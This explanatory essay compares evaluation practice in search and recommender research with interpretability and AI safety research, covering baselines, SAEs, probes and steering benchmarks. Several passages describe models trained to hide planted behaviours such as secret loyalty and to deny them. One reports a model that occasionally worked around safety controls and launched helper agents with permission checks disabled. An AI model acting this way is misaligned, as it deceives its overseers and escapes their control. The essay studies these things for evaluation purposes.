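# Which lessons from search and recommender evaluation transfer to interpretability and AI safety research

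## How search, recommender, interpretability and safety methods are tested

A search engine ranks documents by how well they answer a query. A recommender system picks items, such as films or products, that a particular person is likely to want. Researchers have worked on search since the 1950s and on recommenders mainly since the 1990s, and they have learned a good deal about how to compare methods and how those comparisons go wrong. Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside an AI model, and AI safety research tries to find and prevent harmful behaviour in AI models. Both fields are younger and produce new methods quickly, so their researchers need a way to tell whether a new method beats an old one. How much they can learn from the older fields depends on how similar the tests are.

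### Search

Most laboratory tests of search engines use a test collection, which consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of information needs called topics, and relevance judgments recording which documents answer which topic. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) gives this definition and describes the best-known source of such collections, the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run since the early 1990s.

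One TREC topic has the title "Black Bear Attacks" and asks for documents on how often black bears attack people and why. Suppose a search engine receives the title as its query and returns five documents, and an assessor grades each as not relevant (0), relevant (1) or highly relevant (2). The documents here are invented.

| Rank | Document | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biologists' study of why black bears attack | 2 |
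| 2 | Match report on a hockey team called the Black Bears | 0 |
| 3 | Article on grizzlies with a paragraph on black bear attacks | 1 |
| 4 | Zoo notice about a new black bear cub | 0 |
| 5 | Wildlife officials' plan to reduce black bear attacks | 2 |

Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant. Three of the five are, so precision is 0.6. The measure ignores order, and it treats a passing mention as equal to a full answer. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) takes account of both. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), a survey of search methods, gives the usual formula, in which *rel* is the grade of the document at rank *i*:

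$$\mathrm{DCG}=\sum_{i}\frac{2^{rel_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \mathrm{nDCG}=\frac{\mathrm{DCG}}{\mathrm{IDCG}}$$

A highly relevant document is worth 3 points, a relevant one 1 point and the rest nothing, and the logarithm reduces those points more at lower ranks. The example list scores 3 at rank 1, 0.5 at rank 3 and about 1.16 at rank 5, for a total of 4.66. IDCG is the same sum for the best possible ordering. If the collection holds no other relevant documents, that ordering puts the two highly relevant ones first and scores 5.39. nDCG is therefore 4.66 / 5.39, or about 0.86. If the engine had put the hockey report and the zoo notice first and second, the grizzly article third and the two highly relevant documents last, precision would still be 0.6, but nDCG would fall to about 0.55.

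The grades for each topic are one assessor's opinions. According to *Relatively Relevant* (Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin, 2010), TREC's assessors are typically retired information analysts, who mark a document relevant if it contains anything they would use in writing a report on the topic. They read the documents in an order unrelated to any engine's ranking. Different assessors often disagree about documents, but their grades put competing systems in mostly the same order.

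Judging every document for every topic is practical only in small collections. The TREC-8 collection, built in 1999, has about 525,000 documents and 50 topics, so complete judging would have taken more than 26 million decisions. TREC avoids this by pooling. Research groups submit their systems' ranked lists for every topic. For each topic, the organisers take the top documents from many of these lists (the top 100 for TREC-8), remove duplicates, and give the assessor only the resulting pool. Any document outside the pool counts as not relevant. For TREC-8, the organisers pooled 71 of the 129 submissions, and the assessors made 86,830 judgments, about one for every 300 topic-document pairs.

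Pooling assumes that a varied set of good systems will together find most of the relevant documents. This can disadvantage later engines, which get no credit for a relevant document that none of the pooled systems ranked highly. The assumption seems to have held for TREC-8. Voorhees and colleagues had new assessors judge what more recent engines returned, and the order of the systems hardly changed.

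Evaluation scores are meaningful only when compared with each other. Voorhees stresses in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* that absolute scores change when the assessor changes, and that comparing scores from two different collections is invalid. We therefore can't tell whether an nDCG of 0.86 is good or bad until we run a baseline on the same topics and documents. A baseline is an existing or simple method that attempts the same task as the new one.

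In search the standard simple baseline is BM25, a formula from 1994 that scores a document by the query words it contains:

$$\mathrm{score}=\sum_{t} w_t\cdot\frac{(k_1+1)\,f_t}{f_t+k_1B},\qquad w_t=\log\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5},\qquad B=1-b+b\,\frac{l}{L}$$

The sum runs over the query words *t* that occur in the document. The weight *w* is larger for rare words and depends on *N*, the number of documents in the collection, and *n*, the number that contain the word. The fraction beside it rises with *f*, the number of times the word occurs in the document, but levels off. With *k₁* set to 1.2 and a document of average length, ten occurrences count about twice as much as one. *B* corrects for length, so that long documents do not score higher merely because they contain more words. In it, *l/L* is the ratio of the document's length to the average, and *b* sets the strength of the correction.

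BM25 takes little compute and needs no training. Its main weakness is that it matches only exact words. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* gives the example of a query for a "tragic love story", which misses a text about "star-crossed lovers". When Voorhees and colleagues ran a modern version of BM25 on TREC-8, it ranked 76th of 134 entries. Anyone who proposes a more complex search engine has to show that it improves on BM25.

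### Recommendation

A recommender works from a record of what people rated, bought or watched, rather than from a query. Researchers picture this record as a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, with most of the cells empty. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, describe two classic ways of filling the empty cells.

The nearest-neighbour method finds users whose ratings resemble the target user's and averages their ratings for an item, giving more weight to closer matches. Castells and Jannach show a table of five users and five items in which the first user has not rated items four and five. Three other users gave item four ratings of 1, 2 and 2, and two gave item five ratings of 5 and 3. Weighting each rating by the cosine similarity between that user's row and the first user's (a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction)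 gives predictions of about 1.6 for item four and 4.0 for item five, so the system recommends item five.

Matrix factorisation starts from the assumption that a handful of hidden factors explain people's tastes. It gives every user *u* and every item *i* a short list of numbers, *p* and *q*, and predicts the rating as their dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Training adjusts the numbers to make the following sum small over the known ratings *r*:

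$$\sum_{u,i}\left(r(u,i)-q_i^{\top}p_u\right)^2+\lambda\left(\lVert p\rVert+\lVert q\rVert\right)$$

The second term, whose strength *λ* the researcher chooses, keeps the numbers small, which makes the model less likely to fit noise. Nobody decides in advance what the factors stand for, and they usually have no obvious meaning. Both methods are old but still serve as baselines. Castells and Jannach particularly recommend the nearest-neighbour method as a baseline because it is simple, needs little computation and is still competitive.

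To test a recommender offline, researchers hide part of the stored record of users' behavior, let the system rank items using the rest, and count the hidden items as the relevant ones. They can then compute precision and nDCG much as they do in search. This takes few resources, and anyone with the data can repeat it, but the record is an imperfect guide to taste because a user who never bought an item may have disliked it or may never have seen it.

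The alternative is an A/B test. The operator of a live service randomly assigns users to the current version or the new one, then compares the outcomes it cares about, such as purchases or cancelled subscriptions. Because assignment is random, a difference too large to be explained by chance is very probably caused by the change. Most university researchers can't run A/B tests because, unlike companies, they don't have a service with many users.

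### Interpretability

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how one layer's activations produce the next. A researcher with black-box access can send the model inputs and read its outputs. A researcher with white-box access can also read or change the activations and weights.

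Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways of studying a network's internals in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Some researchers start with a concept and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it. Others break the network into parts and then try to work out what each part does.

The usual tool for the concept-first approach is the probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes at Google DeepMind to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. They ran labelled prompts, some harmful and some harmless, through the Gemini 2.5 Flash model and saved the activations from a middle layer. The simplest of their probes learns one list of weights *w*, takes its dot product with the activations *x* of each of the prompt's *n* tokens, and averages:

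$$f=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j$$

If the score passes a threshold, the system treats the prompt as an attack. DeepMind's researchers measured how often the system flagged harmless prompts and how often it missed attacks. They used prompts that differed from the training data, including much longer ones and known "jailbreaks", which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards.

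As a black-box baseline, Kramár and colleagues also showed the same prompts to a language model and asked whether each was an attack. Their best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash at this task, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since deployed probes of this kind, although they do little to stop attackers who adapt to them.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) belong to the parts-first approach. Single neurons in a network tend to respond to several unrelated things, and one explanation is that the model packs more concepts into a layer than the layer has neurons. An SAE is a small network that tries to unpack them. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the standard form:

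$$z=\sigma(xW_{enc}+b_{enc}),\qquad \hat{x}=zW_{dec}+b_{dec}$$

The encoder turns the activations *x* into a much longer list *z*, whose entries researchers call features or latents. The function *σ* sets weak entries to zero. The decoder rebuilds an approximation of *x* by adding up one fixed direction for each active feature. Training minimises the error in this approximation plus a penalty on the number of active features, so only a few are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept a person could name, but training doesn't guarantee this. The features also come without names, so they have to be labelled afterwards, usually by a language model that reads the texts that activate a feature and writes a description.

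One way to test a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is to replace the language model's real activations with the SAE's approximation and see how much worse the model performs. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which inserting an SAE with 16 million features into OpenAI's GPT-4 cut the model's performance to that of one trained with a tenth of the computing power. This test measures what the SAE loses, but not whether the feature labels are right or the features are useful.

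Steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs in order to change what it writes, comes closer to a test of use. A simple method is to take the average activations on texts about a topic such as baseball, subtract the average on other texts, and add a multiple of the difference at every token. With an SAE, the researcher sets the feature labeled "baseball" to a high value, decodes, adds back the part of the original activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and lets the model continue. If the label is right, the model should start writing about baseball.

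*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a shared benchmark with two tasks, based on lists of 500 concepts. For concept detection, a method has to distinguish texts that express a concept from texts that do not, including harder cases that use a related word in another sense. For steering, the model answers ordinary instructions while the method pushes it towards a concept. A language model judge gives each answer three marks of 0, 1 or 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks. Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while a zero on any of them makes the score zero, so a method cannot score well by making the model endlessly repeat a word such as "baseball". The baselines include prompting, which means asking the model in words to include the concept.

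### Safety

Some safety research tests the tools that people use to examine models. Alignment auditing, the search for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model, is hard to measure because nobody has a list of a real model's hidden behaviours. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore planted the behaviours themselves. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, then trained them not to confess.

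An AI investigator questions one of these models at length, then makes ten guesses about its planted behaviour. A run succeeds if a separate language model finds the behaviour among the guesses. The investigator always has ordinary chat, and Sheshadri and colleagues add one tool at a time. Some tools are black-box, such as writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue. Others, such as SAEs, are white-box. With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs, which is the baseline for judging whether a tool helps.

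Other tests score the model itself. AI companies publish many of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes tests of refusal. Testers send harmful requests and record how often the model gives an undesirable response. They also send harmless requests on sensitive subjects and record how often it refuses. Both counts are necessary because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests alone. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests, but it handled single harmful ones somewhat worse than other recent Claude models. Anthropic ran most of the card's evaluations itself.

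Refusal tests use requests written or chosen for the test, whereas a misbehaviour rate is the share of a model's responses in actual use that contain a specified kind of misconduct. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around safety controls, or starting helper agents with permission checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. This figure leaves out any misbehaviour the monitor missed and covers only use by Anthropic's own staff.

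*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares forecasts of how often OpenAI's GPT-5-series models would misbehave after release with how often they did. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, and made the GPT-5.4 predictions without seeing the outcomes. They excluded conversations with file attachments, so the rates describe only part of the real traffic.

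### When a lesson transfers

An audit of a planted behaviour has a reference answer, as a search topic does. A forecast of misbehaviour can be checked against the released model, roughly as an offline score can be checked against an A/B test. These similarities alone don't make a lesson transfer. It transfers if the conditions that made it true in the first field also hold in the second.

nDCG gives less weight to lower-ranked results, which makes sense for search because people read results from the top and give up part of the way down, as eye-tracking studies have found. When a probe blocks requests automatically, nobody is reading down a list, so there is no reason to give its later decisions less weight. If the probe instead gives a human reviewer a list of suspicious conversations, worst first, and the reviewer has time for only some of them, it makes sense again to give lower-ranked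 items less weight.

Four lessons from search and recommendation are candidates for transfer, each with its own condition:

- Authors who choose and tune their own baselines overstate progress, provided that they gain from a wide margin and nobody else checks the comparison.
- Disputed labels are tolerable if the purpose is to rank methods and the ranking stays stable when the labels change.
- A fixed test set stays valid only while its target does not react to it.
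- Offline metrics need checking against real use wherever a better score might not bring the outcome that people want.

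## Weak baselines in search and recommender research

A new method looks better when it is compared with a weak baseline. In search and recommender research, authors usually choose and run the baselines for their own papers, and they can publish more easily if their method wins. Several research groups have re-examined published comparisons to see how much of the reported progress remains when the baselines are stronger.

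### Search

Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements that don't add up*, gathered the results reported on TREC collections at two leading conferences, SIGIR (1998 to 2008) and CIKM (2004 to 2008). The survey covered 108 papers, according to a shorter account of it, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues.

The main measure was average precision. For one query, this is the mean of the precision values at the rank of each relevant document, counting zero for every relevant document that the engine missed. In the black bear example, the relevant documents were at ranks 1, 3 and 5, where precision was 1, 0.67 and 0.6, so average precision is about 0.76. A system's score is its mean average precision over all topics.

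Scores on TREC-7, a collection from 1998, did not rise over the years, as they should have if researchers had been building on each other's improvements. Many results from 2008 were below the median of the TREC submissions from a decade earlier. When Armstrong and colleagues ran Terrier, a free search engine released in 2005, it scored 0.248 on TREC-7, which beat all but four of the results published since its release. Yet many of the surveyed authors claimed statistically significant improvements. Scores did keep rising on topic distillation, a web search task from TREC 2003, so the survey was able to detect progress.

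The claim that search had not improved at all was too strong. A query can use only the title of a TREC topic or add the topic's longer description. The survey's charts compared title-only results with the highest TREC scores, which mostly came from the longer queries. In *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016) compared them with the best title-only score from TREC instead. Researchers had beaten that score more than once on every collection, and on two collections most published results had. But many authors had still used weak baselines.

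By 2018 many search researchers were working on neural rankers, networks that learn from examples how to score a document for a query. In *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, Jimmy Lin compared the results of two new neural ranking papers with those of BM25 plus RM3. RM3 is a query expansion method that runs the query once, assumes that the top documents are relevant, adds words from them to the query and searches again. The added words can help a search for "star-crossed lovers" find texts about tragic love stories that don't use that phrase. Lin used Robust04, a TREC collection of news articles with 249 judged topics. The best neural model in the first paper had an average precision of 0.2971, and Lin's tuned BM25 with RM3 reached 0.2973. The best neural model in the second paper scored 0.272, against 0.299 for Lin's baseline.

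Two papers may not be representative, so Lin and others then surveyed the literature in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019), extracting scores from 109 papers with results on Robust04. The highest score, 0.3686, dated from 2009. In 65 of the papers, the authors' best result was below what BM25 with RM3 achieves on its default settings. That was true of 12 of the 18 neural papers. Some of the 109 papers aimed for speed or other goals rather than better rankings, so a low score was not always a failure.

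Yang and colleagues also combined five neural rankers with a tuned BM25 plus RM3 baseline, and only one, DRMM, improved it significantly. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* reports that a 2020 study with more neural rankers and different software again found that most could not beat the keyword baseline.

Neural rankers improved with transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Transformers learn from large amounts of ordinary text before they see any relevance judgments, so the shortage of judgments matters less. Yang and colleagues mention an early example, CEDR, whose nDCG over the first 20 results on Robust04 was 0.538. Their own tuned baseline, which most earlier neural rankers had failed to beat, scored about 0.45, and about 0.47 with DRMM added, so a real improvement was still visible against a strong baseline. Lin later changed his mind in print. Ferrari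 Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) note in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* that he recognised the progress transformers had brought to some search tasks, while still complaining about weak baselines.

### Recommendation

MovieLens 10M is a public set of ten million film ratings. Researchers hide a tenth of the ratings and score a method's predictions of them by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Over about five years, researchers reported steadily lower errors for new methods, all clearly below the error for matrix factorisation.

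Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, reran matrix factorisation more carefully. They trained it both in the standard way and with a Bayesian method, which averages over many plausible sets of factors instead of using just one.

| Method | RMSE in earlier papers | RMSE when Rendle and colleagues ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, standard training | 0.8256 and 0.803 | 0.7720 |
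| Matrix factorisation, Bayesian training | 0.8197 | 0.7633 |
| Best of the newer methods (2017) | 0.7634 | not rerun |
| Bayesian matrix factorisation with viewing dates and histories | none | 0.7485 |

Bayesian matrix factorisation, supposedly one of the worst methods on this benchmark, matched the best of the new ones. Adding information about who watched what and when, using techniques about ten years old, lowered the error by a further 0.015. The new methods had taken from 2013 to 2017 to achieve a similar gain.

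The earlier papers had followed accepted good practice. They used public data, and many reported tiny standard deviations. In one paper, the standard deviation for Bayesian matrix factorisation was 0.0004, while the error from setting this method up badly was about 0.056. A significance test measures how much a score varies between runs of the same set-up, so it cannot detect a poor set-up. Rendle and colleagues add that the newer methods might also improve with more careful tuning.

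Most recommender research now concerns ranking items rather than predicting ratings, and the same problem appeared there. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) found 18 papers at four leading conferences from 2015 to 2018 that proposed a neural method for ranking. They asked the authors for any code or data that was not public, waited 30 days for an answer, and could reproduce 7 of the 18. They then compared these seven with simple methods such as nearest neighbours, testing 35 combinations of settings for each simple method.

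Simple methods often beat six of the seven neural methods. One neural method, tested on product ratings from the website Epinions, placed the hidden item in its top five in 42% of cases. Recommending the most popular items to everyone succeeded in 54%, but the original paper had not included that baseline.

Another neural method beat every baseline by a huge margin on one film dataset. This made the researchers suspicious, and they found that the test set shared by the method's developers contained a mix of popular and unpopular films that a random split would be unlikely to produce. On new random splits, the method did slightly worse than recommending popular films on most measures. The seventh method, Mult-VAE, beat all the simple baselines but was not consistently better than SLIM, a linear model from 2011.

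In a larger version of the study, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues examined 26 papers and could reproduce 12. Older methods, now including linear models and matrix factorisation, could beat 11 of the 12. The twelfth was clearly better than the older methods on only one dataset.

In 2025 some of the same researchers repeated the exercise with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. In *Diffusion Models for Recommendation*, Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach report on four such recommenders from the SIGIR conferences of 2023 and 2024. They ran each experiment ten times and counted a published figure as reproduced if it was within one standard deviation of their average and the runs were stable. By this standard they reproduced 1 of 12 figures for one model and 1 of 18 for another. They also tuned 19 baselines, with 50 trials each. Each of the four models did worse than at least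 one baseline, and one of them, CF-Diff, did worse than at least four on every dataset and measure.

The re-examiners tuned the baselines thoroughly but mostly ran the new methods with their published settings. This was less unfair to the new methods than it might seem, because their inventors had chosen those settings for the same datasets and had every reason to choose well. Benigni and colleagues accept that the diffusion models may have had less tuning, but say they wanted to know whether the original comparisons were hard enough to support the original claims. Their results show that the comparisons were too easy, but leave open whether diffusion models could ever make good recommenders.

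### How the comparisons went wrong

Researchers have many baselines to choose from, and some choose weak ones. *RecBaselines2023* (2023), a dataset of 903 recommender papers, lists 363 different baselines, but the average paper includes only about six. Two papers on the same problem may therefore have none in common. Kharazmi and colleagues looked at seven papers on one search problem and classed 44% of the baselines as weak, 56% as medium and none as strong.

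A baseline's age is a poor guide to its strength. Matrix factorisation was a strong baseline despite being old, and some recent neural recommenders are weak ones. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that several authors had used neural collaborative filtering, a 2017 method, as their state-of-the-art baseline. Nearest-neighbour and graph-based methods beat it on one of its two original datasets, and SLIM beat it on the other. If researchers compare neural methods only with each other, each new method can improve on the last while all of them remain worse than a simpler method.

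**Leaving the baseline untuned.** Lin raised BM25's average precision on Robust04 to 0.253 by trying 760 combinations of its settings *k₁* and *b*, whereas the second of the neural papers had reported 0.238. Software differences may explain part of the gap. Lin suspects that authors tune baselines less carefully than their own methods because every improvement to the baseline makes their win smaller, though they need not be dishonest to do this.

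Searching over a baseline's settings doesn't help if the search leaves out the good ones. Matrix factorisation represents each user and item as a list of numbers. The length of that list matters a great deal, and Rendle and colleagues got their best results with 512 numbers. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) reports that researchers working on recommenders that try to infer a user's intentions often cap this length for the baselines, which limits how well the baselines can perform.

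**Copying weak results.** Instead of running a baseline, authors can take its score from an earlier paper. This saves computing time and avoids accusations that they ran the baseline badly on purpose, but it also spreads mistakes. Over five years, numerous papers used the poor scores for matrix factorisation on MovieLens 10M as baselines. Five of the baseline scores that Rendle and colleagues list come from a single 2016 paper. Authors can also copy a baseline's settings. One of the neural recommender papers took the settings for two baselines from the paper that had introduced them, although the data were different.

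Even a correctly measured gain over a weak baseline can mislead, because it may disappear on a stronger system that has already solved the problem the new technique fixes. Suppose a basic search engine answers 60 of 100 test queries well and fails on ten others because the searcher and the documents use different words for the same thing. An existing, better engine uses query expansion, which solves all ten, so it answers 70.

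Ten research groups now each invent a technique for handling different wordings. When a group adds its technique to the basic engine, the engine answers three of the ten difficult queries. The score rises from 60 to 63, and each group truthfully reports a gain of 5%.

| | On its own | With one new technique | With all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic engine | 60 | 63 | at most 70 |
| Better engine | 70 | 70 | 70 |

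All ten papers reported gains, but their techniques work on the same ten queries. Even together, they can't take the basic engine above 70, which the better engine scored before any of this research began. Someone who read the papers and assumed that the gains build on each other would multiply 60 by 1.05 ten times and wrongly expect a score of about 98.

Kharazmi and colleagues found a similar pattern in real systems. They tested techniques that reorder search results to cover several aspects of a query, applying each one to 71 systems that research groups had submitted to TREC. One technique significantly improved 18 of the 19 weak systems, 25 of the 42 medium ones and 1 of the 10 strong ones. Another improved 8 of the weak systems and none of the strong ones, and made two of the strong ones significantly worse. The strong systems still had room to improve. When the researchers used the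 relevance judgments to put the same documents in the best possible order, scores were on average 24% higher than the techniques had achieved.

Gains over a weak baseline sometimes shrink but don't disappear when the baseline is stronger. The original DRMM paper reported that the model raised average precision over a BM25 baseline from 0.255 to 0.279, or 9%. When Yang and colleagues added DRMM to tuned BM25 with RM3, the score rose from 0.303 to 0.315, or 4%.

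In other cases gains do add up. Armstrong and colleagues combined older search techniques and found that their benefits were additive on average, though not always. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2017 study in which diversification techniques did improve strong systems after better tuning. Researchers therefore have to test whether a gain over a weak baseline also holds over a strong one.

### What the remedies achieved

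Armstrong and colleagues built evaluatIR.org, a public database where researchers could upload their results and compare them with everyone else's. They foresaw that few new methods would look competitive there and that papers about them would therefore risk rejection. Nine years later, Lin wrote that the database had never caught on and that several similar projects had also failed.

Lin blamed incentives. A research group that adopts stronger baselines on its own will publish less than its rivals, so no group wants to go first. He proposed that conference organisers ban weak baselines. He also wanted a public leaderboard where researchers would submit working code rather than results, so that the organisers could run the code on hidden test data.

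Good free software makes fair comparisons easier. Lin's group developed Anserini, a research toolkit based on Lucene, the open-source software behind search at companies such as Bloomberg and Reddit. A researcher can run a standard TREC experiment in Anserini by copying a few commands. Anserini's untuned baseline beat the best results in 65 of the 109 Robust04 papers, so even an author who does no tuning can start from a strong baseline. But researchers may not use such software. Terrier was free and competitive from 2005, yet Armstrong and colleagues found that researchers made little use of standard systems.

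The Netflix Prize did get people to improve baselines. Netflix offered it to the first team that could predict its customers' film ratings with an error 10% lower than the company's own system, and a team won in 2009. Contestants gained as much from tuning an old method as from inventing a new one. The RMSE of plain matrix factorisation fell from about 0.94 to about 0.90 as successive teams worked on it, in a contest where a difference of 0.01 was large. A small part of that drop came from a change of test set. When Rendle and colleagues ran the methods properly on MovieLens 10M, those that had done best in the contest also did best there.

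MovieLens 10M also had fixed data and an agreed measure, yet its baselines stayed weak for years. Rendle and colleagues attribute the difference to incentives, because journals and conferences want new methods and rarely publish a better result for an old one. The two cases differ in other ways too, but they fit the condition given earlier for this lesson, that authors overstate progress when they benefit from a wide margin and nobody else checks. Rendle and colleagues would even discourage authors from running many baselines for each paper. They would rather the whole community keep improving the baselines on a few standard benchmarks.

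RecSys, the main conference on recommender systems, opened a track for reproducibility papers in 2020. The track grew from 2 papers that year to 22 in 2025. Said and Bellogín (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, reviewed all 51 papers from those six years. They conclude that the track has made research more transparent and better documented, but has hardly changed how researchers run experiments. The same few datasets, algorithms and measures dominate. Even in this track, 29 of the 50 papers that dealt with recommenders did not describe how the researchers had split their data into training and test sets.

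Much of the track's growth came after 2023, when the organisers began to accept other kinds of work, such as new datasets and software. Only 17 of the papers repeat a single earlier study. For 2026 the organisers narrowed the scope again and asked for reproducibility studies that rerun earlier work and also report new findings.

Said and Bellogín looked only at papers in the track, so their survey can't show whether baselines improved in the rest of the field. Benigni and colleagues' study of diffusion models is more informative about that, because it covers papers published at another leading conference three and four years after the track opened. They found the same faults in those papers. Authors now share the code for their own methods more often. But none of the papers in the study of intent-aware recommenders came with the code for its baselines, and that code was also missing for at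 least three of the four diffusion models. Outsiders can therefore rerun the new method but can't check how well its authors ran the baselines.

Researchers who want ready-made baselines can use an evaluation framework, a software package that contains many recommenders and the code to test them. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025), in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, write that popular frameworks, including Elliot, RecBole and Cornac, can give significantly different results for the same algorithm even with matching settings. The study they cite for this compares only one nearest-neighbour method in RecBole and LensKit. They also cite work in which simple baselines gave inconsistent results across frameworks because the frameworks had different default settings and computed the measures differently. They write that the differences in results are sometimes larger than the improvements claimed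 for new methods.

Search has the same difficulty. Lin describes a comparison of four systems, all described as implementing BM25, that differed substantially in how well they ranked documents. Small decisions, such as how to split text into words and which common words to ignore, add up. A fair comparison therefore needs the baseline's software, version and all its settings, as well as its name. To help provide these details, Said and colleagues are working on the LensKit Codex, which publishes results and tuned settings for common recommenders on a range of public datasets, so that authors don't have to tune the baselines themselves.

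## Weak baselines in interpretability and safety research

Weak baselines misled search and recommender researchers because authors gained from beating a baseline by a wide margin and nobody else checked the baselines. Interpretability researchers have the same incentive, since they too usually run the baselines for their own methods. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) note in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that only a few earlier studies had shown sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helping with a practical task. Each study looked at a single example, and their baselines varied in rigor.

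Outside checks have come sooner in interpretability than in recommender research, though. The poor scores for matrix factorisation on MovieLens stood for about five years, whereas an October 2024 claim that SAEs make better probes was challenged in detail within four months. Google DeepMind has published Gemma Scope, a large set of trained SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models, so outsiders can test SAEs without training their own. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who helped build Gemma Scope and so had a stake in a good result for SAEs, co-wrote Kantamneni and colleagues' largely negative paper.

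So the first condition holds and the second holds only partly. A further difficulty is that interpretability researchers use "baseline" for three comparisons that test different claims.

### What each comparison can refute

Suppose a researcher wants to find conversations in which a chatbot gives medical advice. An SAE has a feature labelled "medical advice", and flagging the conversations that activate it gives the right answer 90% of the time. The table shows invented results for three baselines.

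| Baseline | Result | Claim that the result refutes |
|---|---|---|
| Null control: pick the best feature of an SAE with random weights | 89% | The 90% shows that training found a feature for medical advice |
| Simple alternative: train an ordinary probe on the same activations | 93% | The SAE is the best way to use the activations |
| Black-box baseline: ask a language model to read each conversation | 95% | The task requires access to the activations |

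An SAE can pass one of these tests and fail another. If the null control had scored 55%, the SAE would clearly have learned something, but the probe would still be the better tool. If the SAE had beaten the probe, the researcher might still have done better by asking a language model.

A black-box baseline is a fair test of white-box access only if both sides have the same information and budget. An investigator who can ask a model a thousand questions may beat one who has an SAE and ten questions, but that result would reflect the number of questions more than the value of the SAE.

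### Steering

AxBench compares SAEs with simple alternatives and with prompting. Wu and colleagues took its 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope features, so every concept had an SAE feature that supposedly represented it. Methods that need training got 144 examples per concept, half of which expressed the concept. For steering, they tried 14 strengths for each method and concept, chose the best strength on five instructions and scored it on five others.

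The table gives averages over two layers in each of two Gemma models. The detection score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a method rates a text with the concept above one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5. The steering score runs from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
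| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

LoReFT, another fine-tuning method, scored 0.741 in steering, second to prompting. Wu and colleagues reported that prompting beat ReFT-r1, even though they had invented ReFT-r1 and so had an interest in the result.

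The steering score is a harmonic mean of three marks, for concept, instruction and fluency, so any answer without a zero mark scores at least 1. The SAE's average of 0.165 therefore means that at least 83% of its answers got a zero on at least one of the three. Prompting's score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the SAE scores hardly changed.

The detection scores are harder to interpret because counting words, which needs no access to the model, nearly matched the best methods. A language model wrote the test texts, and Wu and colleagues say the word counts exploit statistical quirks in such texts. The task may therefore be too easy to separate good methods from adequate ones, though the labelled SAE features still did badly on it.

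When Wu and colleagues ignored the automatically written labels and used the training examples to choose a feature, the SAE's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. They accept that these labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas, and that this partly explains the SAEs' poor results.

Jørgensen and Hansen instead labelled SAE features using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions. For each feature, they calculated the share of each post's tokens that activated it and looked for the tag that this share predicted best. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches. They chose a steering strength for each feature separately.

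On several forums, these features steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench (about 0.6), compared with 0.14 to 0.19 for AxBench's SAEs on that model. Prompting with the new labels still did better overall, but the gap between SAEs and prompting almost closed on the score for expressing the concept, so most of the remaining difference must come from fluency and following instructions. When Jørgensen and Hansen turned up a "China" feature and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model recommended the Forbidden City. That answer got full marks for the concept but none for following the instruction, so it scored zero overall.

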